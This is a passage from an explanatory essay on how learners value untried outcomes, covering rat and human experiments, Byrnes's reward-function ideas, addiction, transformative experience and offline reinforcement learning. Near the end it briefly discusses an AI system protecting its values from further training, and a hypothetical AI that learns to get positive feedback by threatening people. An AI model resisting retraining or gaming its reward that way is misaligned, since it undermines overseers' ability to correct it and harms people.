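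*Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* provides evidence that rats valued sound A because they expected a particular food after it, not because A had picked up a pleasant feeling from B. When researchers made the food less desirable, normal rats responded less to A. The researchers also found that inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex while rats were first learning the pairs of sounds prevented the later inference, so the region seems to help build the map as well as read it.

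A similar process occurs in people. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* reports that when participants predicted a reward from something that had never come with one, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex carried information about both the reward and what linked it to that thing.

In these experiments, the learner has experienced every link in the chain but never the whole chain. The inferred value will be wrong if one of the links has changed or does not hold in the new setting. For example, the alley may lead towards the bakery but end at a locked gate. Even a customer who knows the town well can wrongly expect to get through, but this is a mistake about the route rather than the value of the pastries.

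A learner can correct this kind of mistake without receiving any reward. Costa and colleagues measured dopamine release while the rats were learning the pairs of sounds, before any had led to food. The response to B shrank as the rats learned to expect it after A. In other rats, the response returned when B came without warning or after the wrong sound. Dopamine therefore appears to signal errors in predicting events as well as reward. Someone who sees the locked gate from the church can likewise lower the value of the alley without walking down it, if they use the map to work out its value.

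The dopamine response to inferred value was harder to interpret. In the control rats, A and C produced similar amounts of dopamine, even though the rats searched for food more after A than after C. An earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more after A. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the response to A specifically, but because the control rats showed no difference between A and C, this is only indirect evidence that dopamine release carries an inferred value.

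#### Inference from single events

People can also work out a value from events they experienced only once. Nicholas and Mattar, in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events*, showed people six pictures in each round, each paired with a reward or a loss. After 90 seconds of a distracting task, participants received offers such as "blue" or "animal", which they could accept or reject. An offer of "blue" was worth the total for all the blue pictures. Participants had never received a reward for the color itself, so they had to add up its value from the pictures they remembered.

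Suppose a blue butterfly was worth 3 and a blue chair −5. The offer is then worth −2, and the participant should leave it. Someone who has forgotten the chair will take it. In the first experiment, participants recalled a little under two thirds of the pictures and made the right decision a little over 60 percent of the time. The totals they could remember predicted their choices slightly better than the true totals. Participants also took longer to decide in rounds where they recalled more pictures, as expected if they were searching through individual memories. But their response times did not depend consistently on how many of the memories were relevant to the offer, so the search was probably not very selective.

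In five experiments with 535 people, participants relied on individual memories specifically when they did not know, while looking at the pictures, which features the later offers would concern. This suggests that relying on individual memories is most useful when people don't know in advance what will matter. A person who knows that only colour matters can instead keep a running total for each colour. That makes the later decision easy, but leaves them unprepared for a question about animals.

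People estimate the value of something they have never tried from rewards they remember, so gaps in memory cause errors in the estimate. They may even treat forgetting an option as evidence about its value. *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions* describes earlier research in which people chose between two snacks from memory. If they could remember only one, they tended to choose it, even when they liked it less than the average snack.

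### Whether imagined outcomes count as feedback

Reward corrects a value because it comes from outside the learner's own estimates, which an imagined outcome usually does not. Imagining can still change a stored value, and sometimes improves it.

A machine-learning design called Dyna trains a single set of stored values on real, remembered and imagined experience. When the neighbour mentioned that the bakery would stay shut all week, the street's stored value was 6.19. A Dyna learner can correct that value at home by imagining the walk. The imagined walk brings no reward and ends at a shop worth 0, so with a step size of 0.5 the street's value halves each time. After three imagined walks, it is 0.77.

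The learner's value for the street is now more accurate because of the neighbour's news. Imagining the walk only transferred that news from the learner's model of the town to its stored value for the street. If the neighbour had been wrong, imagining the walk would still have lowered the value by the same amount.

Animals may do something similar when they rest. Shohamy and Daw describe a study in which rats saw a reward in a part of a maze that they could not enter. During a later rest, neurons in the hippocampus that signal location fired in sequences that matched the path the rats would eventually take to the reward. The rats may have been applying what they had seen to places they had never been. In another study in the review, changing people's rest periods affected how well they later combined separate experiences.

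People learn much less from imagining an outcome when they are unsure how rewarding it would be. Someone who has never eaten durian can imagine a mouthful, but they will give it the value they already expect it to have, unless innate circuits react to the thought. People can also picture an outcome accurately and still be wrong about how it will make them feel.

Repeated imagining could make a value harder to correct. Suppose a learner values a food by averaging all its experiences of it. It expects tea-jelly to be worth −2 and imagines eating it nine times before trying some and finding that it is worth 8. If it counts the imagined helpings as real, the average is (9 × −2 + 8) / 10 = −1, and it will refuse a second helping. If it counts only the real one, the average is 8. A learner with a fixed step size would not have this problem, because imagining nine helpings worth −2 would leave its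 value at −2, the same as if it had imagined none.

The experiment with the untasted mixtures suggests that a mixture someone has imagined repeatedly can acquire its own memory, which would let the person use its value later without thinking about the ingredients. They might then find it hard to tell an expectation from something they had learned by eating, though the experiment did not test whether people make this mistake.

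Even a mistaken expectation can help someone learn, because they can compare it with the real outcome when it comes. Jones and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal cortex is essential for both behaviour and learning when a value has to be inferred. This suggests that an inferred value can serve as the expected value in a prediction error. Someone who has imagined tea-jelly in detail may therefore learn more from the first spoonful than someone who had no idea what to expect, but they still have to taste it to correct the value they gave it.

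## When innate circuits value an outcome before it is experienced

Someone can work out a value for tea-jelly because they have tasted tea and jelly. An animal that is short of salt for the first time has no comparable experience, because it has never tasted salt in that condition, and all its memories of very salty water may be bad. Yet rats in this position seek salt immediately, which is hard to explain if values come only from past rewards.

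### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a few seconds later the rat received a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Touching the levers did not change what the rats received.

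They soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever and mostly ignored the third.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and began grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80 percent of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws as if tasting something pleasant.

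The rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the control lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that the sugar lever may have taught the rats that levers can be attractive. But that would not explain why the salt lever became attractive and the control lever did not.

Later that day, the rats received the salt water again and reacted to it with pleasure about 40 times as often as on any previous day. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive to them, so they had apparently not needed to taste it to learn that salt was now good.

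Several days later, when the rats had restored their salt balance, the researchers again showed them the lever alone. The lever's value had moved partway back towards aversion. This is also hard to explain with a stored value, because the rats' most recent experience of the salt water had been pleasant.

The update rule cannot produce the sudden attraction. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −10 and the step size is 0.5. When the lever appears and no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−10) = 10, so the value rises to −5. After ten appearances it is about −0.01. These updates bring the value close to 0 but never above it, and they begin only after the first appearance is over. A learner could instead treat "lever while short of salt" as a new state with a high starting value, but the control lever would then become attractive too.

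In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. In salt-deficient rats that saw the salt lever, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens was 1,700 percent higher than in normal rats. In the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, it was more than 450 percent higher. The deficiency alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. These percentages are rough because the rats were divided among four conditions, but they suggest that the response depended on the lever and the deficiency together.

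Rats can also use places to find salt in this way. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005) describes rats that drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When both compartments were empty, rats short of salt preferred the one where they had drunk salt water, and normal rats preferred the other. Their preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the two groups' salt levels.

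### Incentive learning

Rats do not always adjust to a new need so easily. In the 1980s, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without giving any rewards. As Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) explain in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, the rats favoured the action that had produced sugar water only if they had previously had the sugar water and pellets while thirsty. Drinking plain water while thirsty was not enough.

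Dickinson and Dawson called this process incentive learning. The animal learns how good an outcome is in a particular motivational state by consuming it in that state.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when rats became less thirsty. They gave a flavoured carbohydrate drink to 32 rats, half of which were thirsty. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. During the test, the lever produced nothing. The table compares the number of presses in the test with the number in the last training session.

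| When the rats first tried the drink | State at the test | Presses compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed the lever less only if they had tried the drink in that state before. The 107 percent figure for those that had not tried it is not reliably higher than the figures for the thirsty rats, since each group had only eight animals. Their figure fell to 77 percent when the lever began to deliver the drink again, probably because they found the drink less rewarding now.

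In a second experiment, 36 rats tried one drink when thirsty and another when not thirsty. Then, while thirsty, they learned to get one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had produced the drink they had tried when not thirsty. They had therefore learned the value of that particular drink, and could apply it because they knew which action produced the drink.

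Other experiments had the same result with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that rats keep pressing a lever for food after they are no longer hungry, unless they have previously eaten that food when not hungry.

In the original experiment, the thirsty rats had learned that one action produced sugar water, and their innate circuits would have rewarded them for drinking it. But they did not combine the two until they had drunk some while thirsty.

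It is hard to be sure that an animal has never had a relevant experience. When two other researchers used more dilute sugar water, their rats favoured it as soon as they were thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that weak sugar water tasted like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats would have generalised the value of water when thirsty to the sugar water.

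Byrnes raises a similar doubt about the salt experiment. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt before, and their ordinary food may have tasted a little salty. But generalisation from these faint tastes would have had to outweigh dozens of disgusting squirts of the salt water itself, which seems unlikely.

### The lever and the flap

In one of Balleine's experiments, rats pressed a lever to get a food pellet and then opened a flap to reach it. Some learned this while hungry and had never eaten the pellets when full. When Balleine tested them full, they often pressed the lever but did not open the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed the lever slowly but often opened the flap.

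The rats still pressed the lever according to the food's old value, but their use of the flap had already adjusted to their hunger. A person might similarly go to the kitchen out of habit after a large meal and realise only at the fridge that they don't want anything.

The smell of food near the flap might have reminded the rats how hungry they were. But a 1995 follow-up study examined the difference more systematically. Experiencing the food in the new state only slightly affected the action just before eating, and had a larger effect on the action before that. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that the same may be true of cues, with those closest to a reward adjusting most easily when its value changes.

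### Explanations for the difference

#### Cues and actions

Dickinson and Balleine explain the results by distinguishing Pavlovian from goal-directed control. In Pavlovian control, a cue triggers a response because of what it predicts, even if the response is useless, as when the rats gnawed the salt lever and gained nothing. In goal-directed control, an animal acts because it expects the action to produce an outcome it values. According to *Motivational control of goal directed action*, a new motivational state can change the effect of a cue directly, but the animal has to learn a goal's value in that state by experiencing the goal.

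A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas supports this distinction. Rats could get both salt water and plain water in the same cage, one by pressing a lever and the other without doing anything. When they became short of salt, they pressed the lever equally often whichever liquid it had produced, so they apparently did not value it as a way to get salt. The deficiency did make them press more, and this effect was stronger the more salt water they had received in the cage, probably because the cage itself had become a cue for salt and made them more active in general.

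Drugs also affect the two kinds of control differently. Dayan and Berridge report that blocking dopamine receptors with a drug weakens the attraction of cues but leaves incentive learning normal.

The flap is harder to classify because opening it is an action with a useful result, and the flap is also a cue that food is very close. The distinction between cues and actions also does not explain how a cue can get a positive value when the animal has had only bad experiences of what the cue predicts.

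#### Computing the value of a taste

Dayan and Berridge argue that the salt lever must have made the rats expect a particular taste, as well as something unpleasant. They call this model-based Pavlovian learning, because the cue predicts an outcome that the brain can then evaluate. For the salt lever, the calculation could be as simple as this:

V(lever, m) = r(salt taste, m)

Here m is the rat's motivational state, and discounting does not matter because the salt arrives within seconds. The rat has learned that the lever leads to a salty taste, and this holds in every motivational state. If the reward for that taste is −10 normally and 10 during a salt deficiency, the lever's value changes from −10 to 10 as soon as the rat becomes deficient.

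But the rat has never received the reward of 10. A planner that predicts rewards from past cases would have only bad experiences of the taste, so it would avoid the lever. The rat needs access to its reward function, or at least to the part that deals with salt, so that it can evaluate an imagined taste the way a chess program checks an imagined position for checkmate.

Dayan and Berridge recognise this gap and say nobody has proposed a complete algorithm to fill it. They think the innate circuits that fill it could lie below the cortex, because rats without a neocortex can still adjust what they have learned when they newly need salt. Byrnes doubts that this settles the matter because, as far as he can tell, the study they cite did not test whether such rats would seek salt based on an unpleasant memory alone.

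*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, describes one way the value could change. In one version of the model, the brain adds the natural logarithm of a factor κ, which depends on the state of the body, to the stored value of a cue. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −2. Normally κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value stays at −2. If a salt deficiency raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5 and the value becomes about 3. But κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, which requires information about which lever predicts salt, and a stored value of −2 doesn't contain that information.

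*Reward Bases* presents a model that keeps that information. It learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies each value by a weight that reflects the animal's current needs. In a version of this model for the salt lever, the rat would learn that the lever predicts 10 units of salt. With a weight of −1, the lever would be worth −10. If a deficiency changed the weight to 1, the lever would be worth 10 without any further learning.

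The model also explains why the dopamine response to a cue can fall on the first trial after its reward has become less desirable. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rapid fall, without further pairing of the cue with food, in rats that had eaten their fill. But these rats had probably been full before, so they could have learned what food is worth in that state. In the salt experiment, the new weight could not have come from experience of a deficiency, so an innate circuit probably supplied it.

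Dayan and Berridge also consider that thirsty rats may have some idea that sugar water would be good. The new situation would make the rats uncertain, so a habit based on the old value would control their behaviour until a drink removed the uncertainty. The salt lever might be easier because a rat does not have to judge whether its own action will produce the salt. In that case, the rats in both sets of experiments would have a new value but would differ in how they use it.

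#### Short-range predictions

Byrnes proposes that the learned part of the brain produces two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how good a situation or plan is, which can extend far into the future. The second is a set of specific predictions about the body and senses, such as "salt is coming", which fade quickly with delay, distraction or extra steps.

In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem receive the specific predictions and score them according to the body's needs. They score a prediction of salt negatively when the body has enough salt and positively when it is deficient, and the rat does not need to learn this rule.

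The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, so the rat's prediction of salt should have been strong. By contrast, a rat that pressed a lever for sugar water had to walk to another part of the cage, open a flap and drink. When it was deciding whether to press, its prediction of drinking may therefore have been too weak for the innate circuits to respond. The rat would then have to rely on its general estimate, which it could correct only by drinking while thirsty. This would also explain why opening the flap adjusted to hunger before pressing the lever did.

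Dickinson has described a similar experience of his own. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The general idea of watermelon had apparently kept its old value until then, even though the immediate prospect of eating it made him feel sick.

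Byrnes has since said that this account is too simple, at least for people, because some bodily predictions seem to extend further into the future than the watermelon example suggests. He also accepts that differences between salt and sugar water could contribute to the results. Researchers could test his proposal by lengthening the time between the lever and the salt. If he is right, a longer delay should make newly salt-deficient rats less attracted to the lever, even if they still know that salt follows it.

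### Rewards triggered by thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that such predictions can produce actual reward signals. He gives the example of a large spider nearby but out of sight. Evolution can equip the brain to detect a visible spider and produce a negative signal, but it cannot do the same for a hidden one, because no direct sensory sign shows that someone has reason to believe a spider is under the bed.

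Generalisation from visible spiders would make a hidden one seem bad at first. Suppose seeing a spider has a value of −10, and a hidden spider therefore starts at −8. If the reward function responds only to visible spiders, each moment with a hidden one brings a reward of 0. With a step size of 0.5, the hidden spider's value rises to −4, then −2, then −1. The learner would soon be comfortable with a hidden spider, and could feel better about a visible one by closing its eyes.

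But if expecting a spider produces a negative signal of −6, the value moves from −8 to −7 and then to −6.5, and settles at −6. The learner still treats hidden spiders as bad because it keeps receiving negative rewards for them. Byrnes calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals" because the resemblance to a visible spider affects the reward as well as the learned value.

The same mechanism could explain why people feel pleasure when they realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. Their understanding of the remark has changed, though nothing new has happened in the outside world.

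Readers of an earlier version of Byrnes's account of the salt experiment objected that if thinking about food were rewarding, a hungry animal could sit and imagine it all day. Byrnes revised the account and now thinks the brain produces a positive signal when the animal starts to expect salt and a negative one when it stops. If the signals are 6 and −6, an animal that imagines a meal and then gives up on it gains no net reward.

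The salt experiment fits Byrnes's hypothesis about the brain, because the lever made most of the rats react as if they were tasting something good. But Robinson and Berridge did not measure whether the expectation of salt produced a reward signal. Fos shows only which neurons had been active, and the rats could have computed a high value for the lever without receiving any reward until they tasted the salt.

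If Byrnes is right, a learner can receive a reward signal without visiting the state it is thinking about. But the signal would depend on what the learner believes, so someone who wrongly thought there was a spider under the bed would receive the same −6 as someone who was right. To correct the belief, the mistaken person would have to look under the bed or find out in some other way that no spider was there.

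### Where an innate rule can help

An innate rule can give an outcome a suitable value before the animal has experienced it, but only if a rule for that outcome has evolved. Salt is a good candidate because a deficiency can be fatal, wild animals often face one, and taste is a fairly reliable sign of salt. The rule also works with cues that were absent during the animal's evolution, such as a metal lever, because the animal learns what the lever predicts. Robinson and Berridge mention Kenyan elephants that have chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later follow the smell of smoke back to the mountain to find more.

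Natural selection shaped the rule over many generations in which some animals found salt when they needed it and others did not. A rat therefore benefits from its ancestors' experience without repeating it. An unfamiliar job or a share in a new company has no similar evolutionary history, although parts of it, such as approval from other people, may engage innate circuits.

The rule also requires a prediction, and the thirsty rats' innate circuits may not have had one when the rats were choosing what to do.

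Even when both conditions hold, the rule evaluates the outcome the animal predicts, which may not be the one it gets. If Robinson and Berridge had replaced the salt water with poison before the test, the deficient rats would have gnawed the lever just as eagerly, because they would have seen and heard the same things.

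## Choosing whether to have an experience that would change one's values

A customer who has given up on a good bakery would benefit from trying another pastry, and Susie would benefit from going into a coffee shop, because each experience would correct a mistake. Someone who has never taken heroin also has a value that reward has never corrected, but hardly anyone would advise them to try it.

### Refusing an addictive drug

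Byrnes discusses this case in *Reward Function Design*. The brain's reward function would score a highly addictive drug as good, but many people avoid the drug because they choose by their learned value for it, which is low. Since they never take it, the reward function never scores the experience.

Suppose a person values taking the drug at −8, mainly because of what they have heard about addiction, and values staying at home at 0. A first dose would bring a reward of 10, but the drug's value stays at −8 as long as the person stays at home. If they took one dose, the error would be 10 − (−8) = 18, and a step size of 0.5 would raise the value to 1. They would then prefer the drug to staying at home. Real addiction usually takes longer, and a person who thinks about the consequences may still refuse a second dose. But a first dose changes what the person will want next as well as testing the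 old value.

People who drink too much can change how alcohol will affect them by taking disulfiram, which blocks an enzyme that the body needs to process alcohol. If they then drink, a toxic by-product builds up and usually causes flushing, a racing heart, nausea and vomiting. Byrnes describes taking disulfiram as essentially editing one's own reward function to agree with one's learned values. Strictly speaking, the drug changes the physical effects of drinking, while the reward function that makes nausea unpleasant stays the same.

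Disulfiram seems to work mostly through fear of a reaction to alcohol that successful patients never have. *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) combined 22 randomised trials with 2,414 patients. When patients knew what they were taking, those on disulfiram did 0.70 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. When patients did not know whether they were taking disulfiram or a placebo, the drug had no clear benefit. The researchers had predicted this, because patients in both groups of a blinded trial have reason to fear drinking.

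Supervision may explain part of the difference. None of the seven trials with a blinded comparison had someone watch every patient take the pill, while most of the other trials required this. Still, a patient who stays sober for fear of vomiting is relying on a warning about an outcome they have not experienced. Skinner and colleagues point out that a patient in a blinded trial could find out which pill they were taking by drinking a small amount of alcohol.

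### Avoiding experiences on purpose

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which a learner avoids a situation because it expects the situation to change its values. The corridor learner also stays out of B, but without predicting that a visit would change its estimate. To avoid an experience deliberately, a learner has to be able to predict its own learning, as some AI systems now do when they reason about their training.

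Byrnes gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is years into a disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses, even though he might feel much better, because accepting would make him stop working on the project. The same reasoning applies to almost any long-term goal, since people are more likely to achieve a goal if they keep wanting it.

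Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not inevitable. People also have other desires, and many are glad that their values changed as they grew older. A cynic might reply that they are judging the change by their new values, and that they had no choice about it anyway.

A learner avoids an experience that would change its values only when avoiding it looks good by its current values, but other people may disagree with that choice. For example, if an AI system protects its values from further training, its programmer will be pleased if those values are good and alarmed if they are the ones the training was supposed to correct.

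### Updating too little or too much

Byrnes's essay is about a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does. If training keeps updating the AI's desires, they will match the reward function more and more closely, including any flaws. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to get it by threatening people. Addiction is a similar problem in humans, because a drug can produce a large reward without meeting any of the needs that reward evolved to serve.

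If the updates stop early, the AI keeps whatever desires it has at the time. Those desires may depend on accidents such as the order of its experiences, as players' beliefs did in the bee game. Byrnes considers this the lesser danger.

Byrnes worries more about how a fixed desire will apply to new cases. Suppose an AI wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking the person out of their faith fits some parts of the idea of helpfulness and conflicts with others. Byrnes thinks a human would keep considering the case and checking it against their innate social reactions until they knew how they felt. An AI without those reactions could not do this and might settle the question almost at random.

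A reader's comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objects that people learn much of their morality from culture. The reader argues that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. If so, innate reactions settle fewer moral questions than Byrnes suggests, and an AI that learned from human culture might handle new cases better than he expects.

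Byrnes would not stop all updating, because some updates are more harmful than others. He suggests that human compassion already depends on selective updating. He hypothesizes that the brain learns what other people's suffering is like when they are physically present, and stops updating this knowledge when they are absent. Otherwise, someone who betrayed a distant friend and never saw the result might gradually learn to see such betrayals as harmless. In this case, the lack of correction preserves a value that most people would want to keep.

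### Transformative experience

Someone deciding whether to take heroin can learn a good deal about addiction first, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are impossible to value in advance. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Until then, Paul argues, she cannot know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, so she cannot know how much she will value it.

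Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and they could only have learned this by having the experience, as with a first taste of durian. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. She thinks having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

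This creates two problems for the standard method of choosing, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. The prospective parent has no value to put into the calculation. Even if they had one, they might judge the outcome differently once they were a parent. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to have a child, or to remain childless, because of what one imagines parenthood will be like. She allows that there may be other reasons for either choice, although a very good or very bad experience could outweigh them.

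The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reviews the main replies to Paul's argument. One is that people can draw on similar experiences, such as raising a much younger sibling. Paul answers that someone whose experience was similar enough has already been through the transformation. This answer protects her argument but means it applies to fewer people. The argument is most convincing for changes such as gaining a new sense, where the person has had no similar experience.

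Another reply, from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), is that people can often estimate how good an unfamiliar experience will be without knowing what it is like. The paper gives the example of a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to look. Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's ratings is not choosing authentically, because the values are not their own. But a prospective parent may care more about making the right decision than about making it by imagining what parenthood would be like.

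A more serious difficulty is that the experience may have changed the people who recommend it. If everyone who looked into the box then wanted only to look again, their enthusiasm would be a reason not to open it.

Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that this gives no way to prefer one discovery to another. A curious person could use it to justify taking heroin as easily as having a child.

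### Asking someone who has been through it

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people often overestimate how strongly they will react to events and how long their reactions will last. They forget that other events will also occupy their thoughts, and they don't expect to come to terms with a bad event as quickly as they do. Some of these errors can be corrected. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe research in which people predicted life with a health condition more accurately after exercises that drew their attention to how people adapt.

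In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested whether people predict their enjoyment of an experience better from a stranger's report than from imagining it. Female students went on five-minute speed dates with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman saw either the man's photograph and a short profile, or another woman's rating of her own date with him on a scale from 1 to 100. She predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then saw the other information, so all the women knew the same things when their dates began. According to Time (2009), predictions based on another woman's rating had 49 percent less error than those based on the photograph and profile.

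Press reports give the number of women as 33, while the paper's abstract gives 25. Probably eight women supplied the first ratings, one for each of the eight men, and the other 25 made predictions.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly be used to assign them one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of all three, including the unflattering type C. The others saw only how one earlier student had felt about being told they were type C. The researchers then told everyone they were type C. The students who had seen another student's reaction predicted their own reactions with 63 percent less error than those who had read the descriptions.

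National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that most of the women did not expect this: 75 percent thought the profile would have helped them more with the date they had just been on, and 84 percent thought it would help more with a future one.

The method works best when people react alike. Suppose everyone rates a date between 70 and 80. One stranger's rating will then differ from a newcomer's by at most 10, while a guess of 50 will be off by at least 20. But suppose half of people rate durian at 90 and the other half at 10. A stranger's rating will then be exactly right half the time and off by 80 the other half, for an average error of 40. A guess of 50 will also be off by 40. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes a description of durian from Paul's 2014 book as something "you either love or despise", and a newcomer can't tell from that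 which reaction to expect.

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) tests whether transformative experiences are harder to predict than ordinary ones. It compares four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of ordinary ones, with 4,104. The average gap between predicted and reported happiness was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for ordinary ones.

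Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken if these studies measure the kind of prediction she has in mind. However, four studies can't represent the full range of transformative experiences. The statistical test also appears to treat participants, rather than studies, as the independent observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Finding similar errors for transformative and ordinary experiences also doesn't show that people predict transformative ones well, since they may predict both kinds badly.

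This comparison cannot solve Paul's second problem either. A perfect prediction of how happy someone will be after their values change would not determine whether they should want that happiness now. The disarmament campaigner could fully believe that the drug would bring bliss and still refuse it.

### What would make a value correct

Whether the drug refuser's value of −8 is a mistake depends on whether it is supposed to match the reward function, the person's present values, or the values they would have after taking the drug.

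Suppose the first dose brings a reward of 10 and leads to an addiction that brings a reward of −2 every day from the next day on. With a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted future rewards add up to −2, so the dose has a value of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to −18, so the dose has a value of −8.

| What the value should match | How it rates the first dose | Is −8 correct? |
|---|---|---|
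| Reward function, discount factor 0.5 | 8 | No, far too low |
| Reward function, discount factor 0.9 | −8 | Yes |
| Present values | Bad | Yes, if the person has the facts right |
| Values during addiction | Probably good | No, too low |
| Values after recovery | Probably bad | Yes |

The update rule adjusts values to match the reward function. By this standard, the refuser is clearly wrong about how the first dose would feel, but may be right about its long-term value. A drug that brought permanent bliss with no downsides would be a harder case. Taking it would yield more reward than refusing it at any discount factor, so the campaigner's refusal would be a mistake.

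If the choice is judged by a person's present values, the campaigner is right to refuse, and so is the person who wants to avoid addiction. They could still be mistaken about the facts. Someone who turned down an ordinary cup of tea because they thought it contained opium would be wrong by their own standards, and could discover the mistake without drinking the tea. But this standard also protects values that most people would want corrected. A man brought up to hate a neighbouring people might refuse to meet any of them in case he came to like them.

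His later values would count against his refusal, because he would probably be glad to have lost his hatred. But the verdict may depend on which later time one chooses. An addicted person may want the drug more than anything else, but after recovering may regret having tried it. An experience could also pass the test of later values simply by making people approve of it. Parents who love their child seldom wish they had remained childless, but they might have been equally content without children.

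The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values a person has at different times. If the drug is worth −8 to the person now and 8 to the person they would become, weighting the two equally gives a total of 0. Giving 60 percent of the weight to the present values makes the total −1.6, and giving 60 percent to the future values makes it 1.6. The decision depends on the weights, and the person may choose different weights before and after taking the drug. Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people.

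Edna Ullmann-Margalit, another philosopher, suggests approaching such decisions in small, reversible steps, as when a couple live together before they marry. This lets people learn from experience before they commit. It works less well for a highly addictive drug, because even a small first dose could make it harder to stop.

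## Why learning from recorded data misjudges untried actions

Small, reversible steps help only a learner that can take them. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of what someone else did and can't try anything until its training is over. A hospital might want to improve its drug dosing this way, because experimenting on patients would be dangerous. For each step, the record contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The program goes through the record many times and updates its values as if it had taken those actions itself. Researchers know which actions are in the record, so they can see what happens to the values of actions that aren't.

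In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the central problem extrapolation error, the error in a learned value caused by a mismatch between the recorded actions and the ones the learner's own policy would choose. The main cause is missing data, but rarely recorded actions can also cause it, because their few outcomes may be unrepresentative and training gives them little weight.

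More training on the same record doesn't remove the error. As Fujimoto and colleagues note, Q-learning with a table of values leaves the initial value of every unrecorded action unchanged, just as the corridor learner did for B.

### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose a delivery company has a year of trip records. Every driver crossed a bridge to a roundabout and took exit A, which leads to a reward of 5. Exits B to E would also have led to 5, but nobody took them. A neural network trained on the records correctly values A at 5 but has to extrapolate for the others, which it values at 8, 6, 4 and 2.

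These errors average zero, so the network isn't biased towards untried exits. But Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the roundabout, which is the 8 for exit B. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to have a large positive error, and this error tends to be larger when there are more options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates is too high by 1.5 on average, and the highest of 100 by 2.5.

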